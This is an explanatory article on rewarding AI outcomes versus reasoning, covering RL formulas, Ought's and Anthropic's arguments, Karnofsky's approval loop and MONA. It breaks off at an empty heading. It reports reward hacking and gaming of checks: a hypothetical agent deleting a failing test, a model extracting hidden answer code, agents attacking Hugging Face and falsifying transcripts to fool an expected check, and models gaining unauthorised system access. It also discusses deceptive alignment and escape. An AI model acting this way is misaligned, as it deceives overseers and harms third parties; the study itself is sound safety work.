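# Rewarding Reasoning or Rewarding Results: Process and Outcome Feedback in AI Training

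## What it means to reward a result, and what it means to reward the reasoning

Outcome feedback and process feedback are two ways of training an AI system by reward. An overseer who gives outcome feedback scores what the system achieved, such as a right answer, a program that passes its tests, or a won game. An overseer who gives process feedback scores how the system got there, usually one step at a time. The distinction applies to any system that learns from rewards, but the current debate is mostly about large language models, which can write pages of working before they answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a natural-language task, using grade-school word problems. Rewarding checked answers has since become a standard stage in building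 reasoning models. Whether developers should also reward the reasoning, or reward it instead, is still disputed.

### How a reward changes a language model

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text plausibly and does little else. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), it might follow "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. Later stages train the model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning is one of them. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts, whereas in the earlier stages it learns by imitating text.

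The model being trained is called the policy. It is a rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next output, and it is usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a task $x$, the policy produces a trajectory $y$, which is everything it writes and does during the task. A step is a part of the trajectory that an overseer scores on its own, such as a line of algebra, or an action together with the environment's response to it. The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its model to put each step on a new line, so that the people labelling its work had clear units to mark. The overseer can be a person, another model, a program or some mix of these, and its verdict reaches the training algorithm as a number, the reward.

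Training then repeats a short loop. The policy attempts a task, the overseer scores the attempt, and an optimiser shifts the weights so that well-scored attempts become more probable. The simplest version of that last operation is the REINFORCE estimator, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes for language models as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx (R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

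Here $J$ is the average reward that training is meant to raise. Each term in the sum is the direction to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more likely, given the task and the tokens before it. $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the reward expected on this task. The update makes every token in the trajectory more likely if $R$ is above $b$ and less likely if it is below.

A single number multiplies the whole sum, so the formula rewards or penalizes a clever line and a blunder in the same attempt equally. Bista describes this as the main problem with the estimator. Reinforcement learning researchers call it credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many decisions deserves the credit or blame for one final score.

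A reward's effect depends on the baseline it is compared with. A common method is to have the policy attempt the same task several times and compare each attempt with the group. In Bista's worked example, four attempts at one maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the four attempts pushes of about +0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and +0.91. The half-right attempt is mildly discouraged because its reward of 0.5 is below the group's mean. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how much the policy can change to increase its reward.

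### The two rewards as formulas

An outcome reward depends only on the final result:

$$R_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A reward computed by an automatic check, such as an answer key or a test suite, is called a verifiable reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward can also give partial credit, as when a developer sets the reward for code to the fraction of tests that pass. Either way, the reward does not depend on how the model reached the answer.

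A process reward adds up scores for the steps:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the overseer's score for step $t$, given the task and the steps before it. In the simplest scheme $r_t$ is +1 for a correct step, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for a doubtful one. Lightman and colleagues had their labellers use three such marks, and the neutral mark covered steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. Since people cannot mark every step of every attempt in a long training run, developers often train a process reward model (PRM) on a sample of their marks and let it do the scoring. Its counterpart, the outcome reward model (ORM), learns to predict whether a whole solution ends in the right answer.

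Two process rewards with the same formula can score the same solution differently, depending on how its steps were labelled. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. They then labelled every step before it correct and every later step incorrect, even if a later step was fine on its own. Lightman and colleagues gave no labels after the first incorrect step.

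The two rewards are also formally closer than their names suggest. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that divides a trajectory into pieces and scores each one. On that definition, an ORM is the trivial case with one piece. This is correct, but it covers only how finely the trajectory is divided, not what the score depends on. For example, an examiner who gives a whole proof a single mark for soundness hasn't divided it, but can still fail a right answer because the working is bad.

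In one experiment, Lightman and colleagues built something close to that examiner by having their large step-grader supply a single label for each complete solution. They classified this as outcome supervision, although the labels were sensitive to the reasoning. Published usage is loose elsewhere too. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that training an ORM or a PRM does not require data collected under the matching kind of supervision. When a paper reports that "process supervision" did better or worse, it helps to check what the overseer read.

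### One fraction, graded both ways

In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from a book by Haim Shapira. Shapira was teaching probability to engineering students and reached an answer of 16/64. He struck out the two sixes and wrote 1/4. No student commented for more than a minute and a half.

Suppose a policy is asked to simplify 16/64 and makes two attempts. Attempt A cancels the sixes, which is an invalid method but happens to give the right answer. Attempt B correctly divides top and bottom by 16, then miscopies its result in the last line. The outcome rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B. With their average, ½, as the baseline, every token in A gets a training signal of +½ and every token in B gets −½. The process reward uses the +1, 0, −1 scheme with no baseline, and each score applies only to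 the tokens of its own step.

| Attempt | Text | Push from the outcome reward | Push from the process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | There is a 6 above the line and a 6 below it. | +½ | 0 |
| A | Cancel the sixes. The answer is 1/4. | +½ | −1 |
| B | 16 divides both numbers. | −½ | +1 |
| B | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, which gives 1/4. | −½ | +1 |
| B | The answer is 1/6. | −½ | −1 |

The outcome reward makes digit-cancelling more likely and proper division less likely. The process reward does the reverse and also discourages the copying slip. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) gives this as an advantage of process rewards, since they can steer a model towards correct reasoning even when the final answer is wrong.

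That advantage depends on how the trainer uses the step scores, though. Suppose the trainer adds them up and applies the total to the whole attempt, as the formula for $R_{\text{proc}}$ on its own would suggest. B then totals +1, so training reinforces all of its text, including "The answer is 1/6". When Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to rank finished solutions, they instead scored each solution by the product of the probabilities that its steps were correct. Under that rule, one obvious mistake gives B a low score, however good the rest is.

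Over a wide spread of problems, outcome feedback would discourage digit-cancelling too, even though it rewards the trick on some fractions. Leaving aside trivial cases, the trick works for only four fractions below one with a two-digit numerator and denominator: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. On 12/24 it gives 1/4, which fails the check. Outcome feedback cannot weed out bad methods that reliably pass the check on the training tasks.

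Attempt A shows the kind of error that Uesato and colleagues measure with their trace error rate, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one incorrect step. They had to hire people to estimate this rate because no automatic check would find such errors. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also scores the validity of a model's working separately from its answers.

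This kind of error barely arises in the games where reinforcement learning had its early successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) contrasts language models with Go, where every action is valid if the simulator is set up correctly. A winning game may contain weak moves but no illegal ones. A language model can write any sentence, and even before reinforcement learning it produces many wrong or incomplete chains of reasoning that happen to reach the right answer.

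### Three meanings of "process"

So far "the process" has meant the written lines of working. People who argue about process feedback use the word in at least three ways, and a slightly richer example helps to separate them.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The agent writes, "The date parser mishandles leap years, so I will correct it." It then deletes the failing test, and the remaining tests pass. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it.

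"Process" can mean three things. The first is the written reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought. In this example it is the sentence about leap years, and an overseer who grades only that text finds nothing wrong. The second is the sequence of proposed actions, which here are to open a file, delete some lines, and run the tests. An overseer who reads the actions catches the problem at once. The third is the computation inside the network, the arithmetic that produced both the sentence and the deletion. An overseer can read the reasoning and the actions, but for the most part nobody can read the computation.

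A model's written reasoning is distinct from its computation, though the two are easy to confuse because the text looks like thinking. The network takes in all the text so far, passes it through its layers and produces a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. A line of working is therefore an output of some runs and an input to later ones. Later runs can use it, as someone doing long division uses a subtotal they wrote down, but nothing in this process forces them to. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it states the considerations that produced the answer, and faithfulness has to be established case by case.

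Much of the disagreement over process feedback comes from people switching between these meanings, and two of the texts that shaped the debate use different ones. Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision rewards a model for following a chain of thought that humans endorse, so the process they mean is written text. A 2022 essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought describes systems built from components whose individual roles people understand, which is a requirement on how the system itself works. Someone who says "we can supervise the process, it's right there in the transcript" and someone who replies "nobody knows what process these models follow" may both be right, because the first is talking about the transcript and the second about the network.

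### Why the network is opaque

An opaque model is one whose internal computation people cannot read well enough to say why it produced an output. A model can be opaque even to its developer, who can print every weight and every intermediate number the network computes to produce a token, because nobody knows what most of those numbers are for.

In an ordinary program, somebody wrote each function to do a particular job, and a reader can check whether it does that job. A neural network's weights start out more or less random, and an optimiser repeatedly nudges all of them in whatever direction improves the network's overall score. The model that Uesato and colleagues trained had 70 billion weights. Nobody assigns a role to any part of the network, so there is no specification to check it against.

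Ought illustrates this with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. Its designers gave it three networks. One turns observations into states, one (the "dynamics" network) predicts the next state, and one predicts values and moves. Training fitted all three together to maximise reward and to agree with each other, so the dynamics network need not contain anything a person would recognise as the dynamics of chess. Its name suggests a world model, but only describes what the designers hoped it would learn. Researchers can recover some of what happens inside networks, for instance by training a small classifier (a probe) to detect a property such as deception in the intermediate numbers, but this falls far short of understanding the whole computation.

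Ought also remarks that neural networks are always trained on outcomes to some extent, whatever the overseer intends. This applies to step-level rewards too, because written reasoning is itself an output of the network. The score $r_t$ depends on the task and on what the policy has written or done up to step $t$, so two different computations that produce the same text and actions earn the same reward, which gives no basis for favoring one over the other. Rewarding the steps constrains the text much more tightly than rewarding the answer does, but it affects the computation only through that text.

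### What each kind of feedback costs

Results are easy to score where a reliable check exists. Lightman and colleagues could grade final answers automatically, whereas their step-level data took 800,000 human labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. But a check covers only what it tests for, and the agent that deleted a test still passed. Judging the reasoning gives more detailed feedback but takes more work. Automatic labelling reduces that work but introduces errors, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Learned graders can also be biased or hackable, which *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts with the reliability of a trustworthy answer check. The written reasoning may also matter less to the answer than it appears to. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues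 trained a small model on checked answers alone and found that cutting its reasoning short made little difference to its answers on 18 of 40 tasks.

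## The case for supervising the process

The main argument that process feedback is worth its extra cost concerns tasks that are much harder to check than school mathematics. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought made it in April 2022, and the AI company Anthropic endorsed a similar aim in March 2023. Both groups wanted future, more capable systems to do useful work on problems with no answer key. The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Stuhlmüller and Byun thank for discussions.

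### Approval in place of goals

One way to build a capable agent is to give it a goal. The designers write a function $U$ that scores states of the world, and the agent picks whatever action it expects to lead to the highest score. If $U$ is slightly wrong, a capable agent pursues the wrong thing and has a reason to resist correction. Christiano proposed dropping the goal. In the version given in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises $V(a)$, the extent to which its human operator would consider $a$ a good action upon reflection. Since the agent is uncertain about both quantities, it works with expectations:

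$$a_{\text{goal}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(\text{outcome of } a)], \qquad a_{\text{approval}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a)].$$

The operator still cares about consequences and should rate an action higher if they expect it to turn out better. But the rating depends on what the operator can foresee, whereas $U$ depends on what actually happens.

Christiano thought rating actions would be easier to get right, because scoring outcomes properly could require an overseer who can evaluate the whole future. To rate actions, developers could start with a simple agent and an ordinary human overseer, then improve both together. He also expected mistakes to do less damage, because careless ratings produce a lacklustre agent rather than one that works against its users, as a carelessly written goal can. The drawback is that the agent only does what looks good to both itself and its operator. At chess,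 it would play the moves its operator thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

The rating for each step should reflect how much is at stake, which a simple right-or-wrong mark leaves out. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes its operator knows for certain whether it will. If the operator rates the best action 1 and any other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the operator instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.999, because it wastes only a little time, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.999 and the agent takes it.

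An operator may also approve of an action because they misunderstand it, and an agent that maximises approval might search for such actions. Christiano's answer was to apply approval inside the agent too, so that it chooses which calculations to run based on whether the operator would endorse running them. An operator wouldn't endorse a search for actions they would misunderstand. Ought similarly proposes systems in which every part does a job that people understand.

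### Tasks whose results arrive too late

Ought makes two arguments, one about the capabilities of future AI systems and one about their safety. The capability argument is roughly as follows.

1. Training on outcomes requires results that the overseer can observe, in sufficient numbers and soon enough to use.
2. For multi-decade forecasts, government policy, institutional planning and research on AI alignment, such results are somewhere between expensive and impossible to collect.
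3. People can still judge much of the work on these tasks by examining how someone did it.
4. Therefore process feedback can train AI systems for important tasks that outcome feedback cannot reach.

If developers train AI on outcomes alone, it is likely to improve fastest at tasks where results come quickly. Ought's examples include keeping people engaged with videos, persuading them in short conversations, and predicting consequences 30 minutes ahead rather than 30 years. Society would then have AI that is powerful at changing the world but less able to work out which changes should be made.

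To support the third premise, Ought points to cases where people trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. Archaeologists can't go back and check when the earliest stone tools were made. They date the tools by the sediment around them, and they estimate the sediment's age from minerals that reflect the past polarity of the Earth's magnetic field.

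These examples probably depend on outcomes more than the argument implies. Engineers understand a telescope's modules partly because they have tested similar ones, and geologists have compared dating methods with one another. The third premise is therefore most convincing for new tasks made up of familiar kinds of work. It is weaker for tasks like 30-year political forecasts, where experts have had few chances to learn which methods succeed.

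### Measures that come apart from what they measure

Ought's argument about safety applies even when results arrive promptly.

1. Nobody can specify everything they want from a complex task, so developers reward a measurable stand-in, or proxy.
2. Training favours whatever raises the proxy.
3. A capable enough system will have ways to raise the proxy that do nothing for the real objective, or damage it, and some of these will be easier than doing the job.
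4. Therefore enough optimisation on outcomes will produce systems that raise the proxy alone.

In the extreme cases Ought has in mind, systems compromise sensors or corrupt institutions because that is the easiest way to get a good evaluation.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which the company published in January 2025, provides notation for the gap. Call the reward that developers can compute $R$ and the one they would use if they could $R^*$. Then

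$$R = R^* + (R - R^*),$$

and an optimiser that sees only $R$ can raise it through either term. A weak system may have no idea where the errors are, so its easiest route is to improve at the task. A system that can predict $R - R^*$ can aim for the errors. Anthropic compares it to a student who is cleverer than the teacher and learns to write answers that get high grades, though the student knows they are flawed.

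The same reasoning applies to process feedback. Anthropic's example of $R$ is a reward for answers that fallible human annotators judge to be correct, and annotators who judge steps are fallible too. Ought's case therefore also depends on errors in judging short, well-understood steps being harder to exploit than errors in judging final results. Ought believes they are, because a model could carry out serious deception if it could develop something like a new branch of science that its overseers can't follow, and a component with little computation and little unreadable memory has less opportunity to do that.

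In 2022 Ought regarded all this as a problem for later, because AI systems were not yet good at gaming their metrics. That is no longer true. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. By METR's definition, cheating included exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

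| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Still, the highest is more than twenty times the lowest, and the top and bottom rows differ only in whether a pass obtained by cheating counts. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend on the model alone.

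A more serious case came in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Many of the agents had been looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were accidentally impossible to solve as intended.

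The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark required. They held back because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the answers in the intended way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents still put extensive effort into faking or altering the record, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale.

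Both cases support the claim that capable systems will find ways to raise a score without doing the job, but neither shows that process feedback would have prevented this. At Hugging Face, the agents seem to have held back from simply submitting their answers because they expected a process check, and that expectation then gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence.

Both were also tests, so they do not show what taught the models to behave this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's own incidents, in which models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. But according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic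 cautioned that reward hacking was not a confirmed cause of its incidents and might not be the only one. It is plausible, but unproven, that gameable training rewards contributed to the incidents.

### Breaking a long task into short ones

Ought proposes breaking a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, an approach known as factored cognition. People can then demonstrate or grade each short task without waiting for the outcome of the long one.

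Ought works through the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. They first specify what kind of iron they mean, what benefits they hope for, and how the answer will affect their decision. Then they search for candidate papers and check each study, keeping only those that address their question in a similar population, are randomised controlled trials or meta-analyses of such trials, and have an acceptably low risk of bias. They write a summary that explains the remaining evidence. If no studies remain, they relax the question and search again.

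An overseer who has no idea whether iron supplements work can still check whether a study was randomised. If the summary turns out to be wrong, the overseer can also look for the step that went wrong. These checks don't show that the list of steps is good, and Ought admits that this list is far from a great process. The system could propose its own breakdown of the task, since choosing the subtasks is itself a subtask, but somebody would then have to judge that choice, which may be the hardest part of the job.

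Most real systems would mix the two kinds of supervision. For question answering, Ought describes three designs:

| Design | What the developer builds | What each part learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | One network that maps questions to answers, perhaps with a search component tuned along with it | The quality of the final answer |
| Process-based | Separate networks that write search queries, pull out relevant extracts and condense long answers | Human demonstrations or feedback on that part's own job |
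| In between | The same separate parts | As in the process-based design, except that the query writer learns whatever leads to highly rated answers |

WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions, is Ought's example of a design between process and outcome supervision. Even a small amount of outcome feedback could teach the part that writes search queries to seek out confident sources, including unreliable ones, if raters prefer confident answers. Training that part only to imitate how careful people search would not reward this.

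The process-based design also requires more than a process reward model, which only grades the lines that a single network writes. But each of the design's separate parts is a neural network whose internal workings people can't read.

Ought illustrates the role of foresight with the example of a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns on past trades, product launches and hiring decisions, so it comes to favour actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. MONA, a later training method, builds this kind of advance approval into reinforcement learning.

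### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) presents the same contrast through an analogy with coaching. A person can learn a skill by trying new strategies until one succeeds, or by having an expert teach them the methods that lead to success. With an expert's teaching, it may not matter much whether they succeed during practice. Anthropic calls this second approach process-oriented learning and claims three benefits for it, "at least on a conceptual level".

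- Human experts will continue to understand the individual steps that AI systems follow, because the systems will have to justify those steps to people.
- AI systems will earn no reward for succeeding in inscrutable or harmful ways, because rewards will depend only on how effective and comprehensible their methods are.
- AI systems should earn no reward for problematic sub-goals such as gathering resources or deceiving people, because humans or their proxies will mark down individual steps of that kind.

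All of these depend on what the overseer can recognise. In the last case, training can discourage a grab for resources if some step looks like one, but a system could acquire a lot of computing power through many requests that each seem reasonable. The first also depends on the justification a system gives for a step being its real reason for taking it.

Anthropic also limited its endorsement. It thought process-oriented learning might be the most promising route to safe and transparent systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities". An example from Christiano helps explain why the method might stop working beyond that level. In it, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseers can either approve the design and see what happens, which means judging by results again, or refuse and permanently give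 up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

Even below the ceiling, Anthropic did not expect process-oriented learning to be enough. If this and related work succeeded, Anthropic expected its models to appear aligned even on very hard tests. The models could then be safe or only pretending to be, and Anthropic hoped research into the inner workings of neural networks would help tell the difference. Anthropic also wanted to find out when safety problems arise in training that mixes process and outcome feedback.

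Anthropic seems to have used the term less since then. The January 2025 recommendations have headings for scalable oversight (supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors) and for whether written reasoning is faithful, but none for process-oriented learning. That is weak evidence, because Anthropic describes the recommendations as suggestions for other researchers, not a list of its own projects. No title on Anthropic's dated list of its alignment research mentions process-oriented learning up to July 2026. The closest match is a July 2023 paper on having models break questions into subquestions to make their reasoning more faithful. None of this amounts to a retraction, and Anthropic may have folded the aim into other work or lost interest.

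When discussing training in 2026, Anthropic emphasises repairing the environments that models learn in. In its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, it describes renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and warns that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

### Why outcome training tends to take over

Ought worried that the process-based systems in its own programme might not stay process-based. It calls outcome-based optimisation an attractor, meaning that systems tend to drift into it and stay there.

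The developer of the process-based question answerer might record how often users like the final answers, then notice that adjusting all the networks together raises that number. After enough adjustment, the query writer may produce strings that no person would recognise as sensible queries but that make the next network perform better. The system then scores better but is closer to MuZero, because each network has been adjusted to raise the overall score and nobody can interpret it in isolation or grade it on its original job.

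Ought concedes that a developer can almost always do better on any one metric by training the whole system together. Computer vision and language processing both started with more structured systems, which lost to networks trained end to end. Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting process feedback, and that their research taste favoured outcome-based training even where it worked worse. In 2022 Ought could still say that process-based systems were ahead, because most software used little machine learning. Training on checked answers has since spread and moved the frontier towards outcome-based systems, as Ought feared.

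The hope was that advanced process-based systems could protect themselves. Suppose one part of such a system suggests changing some weights to improve a metric, even though the change would make the system harder to interpret. Another part evaluates the reasoning given for the suggestion and rejects the change because it would break the rule that every component must have a clear role, independent of the global objective.

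That story leaves out the people who run the system, who have to install the rule and can remove it when a competitor's less readable product does better. Ought acknowledges that the pull towards process looks much weaker than the pull towards outcomes. The mechanism also protects only individual systems, and it assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that don't.

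Companies might keep some systems modular to save money, even if they wouldn't do so on principle. A company that makes robot arms could train one network to go directly from camera images to movements, or it could combine a general vision network with a general control network. The second option may be much cheaper if many products share the general networks. But the company could save the same money even if nobody could read what passes between the networks, and it could still tune the combination on results.

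Ought would be satisfied if most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome optimisation, by the time AI transforms the economy. It predicted that trouble with early advanced systems would make the advantages of process supervision clear, and that people would then switch to it for the most important uses if somebody had developed the know-how. There has now been trouble, but the early responses don't look like that switch, and they leave developers free to keep training on outcomes. Fortune reports that OpenAI added monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Anthropic has been repairing its training environments and adding evaluations.

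## Approving each step before its consequences are seen

Ought wanted developers to build systems from parts whose jobs people understand. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has described a kind of process-based supervision that drops this requirement. The network can be entirely opaque, because overseers control only when the system may act on the world and what its training signal depends on. Karnofsky credits the idea mainly to Christiano. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes (2023) reconstructs the scheme from a long exchange with Karnofsky and argues that it would make a powerful system much less useful, perhaps useless.

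### How the loop works

Byrnes's example is an AI system that has to find a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensor some cars use to measure distances. Training repeats the following loop.

1. The system thinks, for up to some maximum time, without access to the outside world. It can use a scratchpad and even a stored copy of the internet, but it can't send data anywhere or talk to anyone.
2. It proposes one step, such as an email to a supplier or a command to run on a server.
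3. For a small, random fraction of proposals, an overseer pauses the system and judges how reasonable the proposal looks, perhaps by comparing it with other proposals the system might have made. Nobody carries out the proposal during this audit.
4. The training algorithm updates the system on that judgment alone. The update covers only the thinking since the previous step and treats everything earlier as fixed.
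5. The rest of the time, a simple script can carry out each proposal at once, and the system sees the result before it thinks again.

The main difference between Karnofsky's loop and ordinary reinforcement learning is that the consequences of a step don't affect how the system learns from it. Suppose the system lies to a supplier about who it works for, the supplier sends a useful document, and the project goes well. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make emails like that more likely because the project succeeded. In Karnofsky's loop, the system would learn only from what an overseer thought of the email before it was sent.

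Overseers don't have to see the system's reasoning. A system could brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can follow and then propose an email, and this would still count as process feedback, provided the system had no internet access or human contact during that time. Byrnes's first reaction was that each proposal is then just the outcome of a black box.

### What the loop prevents

Karnofsky's scheme targets a failure that builds up gradually. A system occasionally does something slightly manipulative, or acquires a little more money or influence than its task calls for. Nobody notices, and because the behaviour helps with the task, training reinforces it. Over many rounds the system becomes bolder and better at this, until people can no longer control it. The loop prevents this because training only updates the system on thinking it did while cut off from the world, so the system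 can't earn a reward by successfully gaining influence.

Byrnes considers two ways the loop might fail, but agrees that it solves this problem. First, the system might break out of its isolation a little, score better with the help of the live internet, and so learn to break out more. He finds that far-fetched for a system that isn't already trying to escape, and thinks ordinary computer security could deal with it. Second, training might reward proposals that look better to auditors than they are. Byrnes is sure this will happen to some extent. He expects the system's explanations of its proposals to become more elaborate and turn into manipulation, or even disinformation where auditors can't check for themselves. But he accepts Karnofsky's answer that a habit of overselling proposals isn't the kind that leads to a system escaping human control. That seems right for emails to suppliers,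 but it depends on how much damage a single approved step can do.

The loop offers less protection against a system that behaves well throughout training and then turns on its operators because it has picked up long-term goals. Byrnes thinks such goals could develop even though training rewards only the next proposal. Auditors care about the future, so the system has to predict the future to predict what they will approve. A system that wanted certain things to happen later would therefore tend to do well in audits, and training would strengthen its long-term preferences. Those preferences would conflict with the auditors' approval only in unfamiliar situations, where correction might come too late. Karnofsky considers this scenario noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes, though both men are guessing about how future systems will learn. Byrnes would rather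 shape the system's motivations directly, through training that acts on its internals.

### MONA's objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, stated the idea mathematically and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and Byrnes has since added a note to his essay saying that the idea he described now also goes by that name. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah ask whether developers can still prevent AI systems from doing bad things if they know it will happen but also know they won't be able to tell when.

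Their answer relies on a distinction between two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes one undesired action that earns a high reward, such as telling users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward. Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on where the overseer draws the boundaries between steps. If each action is a separate step, the coding agent that deletes a failing test earns nothing for the deletion until it runs the remaining tests, so the hack is multi-step. If the whole session counts as one step, the same hack is single-step.

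MONA is designed for the multi-step kind. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning learns to choose, in situation $s_i$, the action

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right] \right),$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. The second term makes the agent plan ahead. An early action becomes attractive if it leads to high rewards later, by whatever route. MONA removes that term and puts the overseer's judgment in its place:

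$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic because it covers only the current step, but the approval is non-myopic because the overseer thinks ahead. If $r^I$ is always zero, this is close to Christiano's approval-directed agent.

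To train a language model this way, the developer splits each trajectory into steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual update on each step. The REINFORCE formula multiplies every token in the attempt by one reward $R$, but under MONA each token's multiplier depends only on the reward for its own step.

The approval can come from a handwritten rule, a person, a model trained on people's preferences, or an AI approver. Deciding whether to approve a step may take far more effort than the agent's own work, up to an entire research project. But the approval must not depend on what happened after the agent acted. This rules out several popular automatic methods, which score a step by checking what it leads to.

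Developers can also combine step-level scores with ordinary reinforcement learning, which is often what people mean by process supervision. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. Training still credits earlier steps for later rewards, so the agent learns a process that looks good and also leads to high rewards later, whether or not the overseer would want the result.

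### A two-step example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It can write honest tests, which cover the problem, or trivial ones, which almost any program would pass. Both kinds are technically correct and earn the agent a reward of 1. The agent earns another 1 if the program passes those tests, which happens with probability 0.6 for honest tests and 1.0 for trivial ones. An overseer reads the tests before the agent writes the program, and gives honest tests an approval of 0.5 and trivial ones 0.1. Later rewards are not discounted.

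| | Honest tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (1 + chance of passing) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| MONA (1 + approval) | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with the approval added | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy, while MONA favours tests that properly check the program. MONA still trains the second step on whether the program passes, so the agent also learns to write code that passes the tests it has.

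The last row shows step-level feedback without myopia. The approval makes honest tests more attractive by 0.4, but the easier second step makes trivial tests more attractive by the same amount. On a slightly harder problem the agent would go back to trivial tests, so the overseer would have to know how much a hack might gain and set the approval high enough to outweigh it. Under MONA, the chance of passing later doesn't affect the choice of tests, so the overseer only has to prefer the honest tests by some margin. Without any approval, both kinds of test score 1, and MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

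### What the theorem establishes

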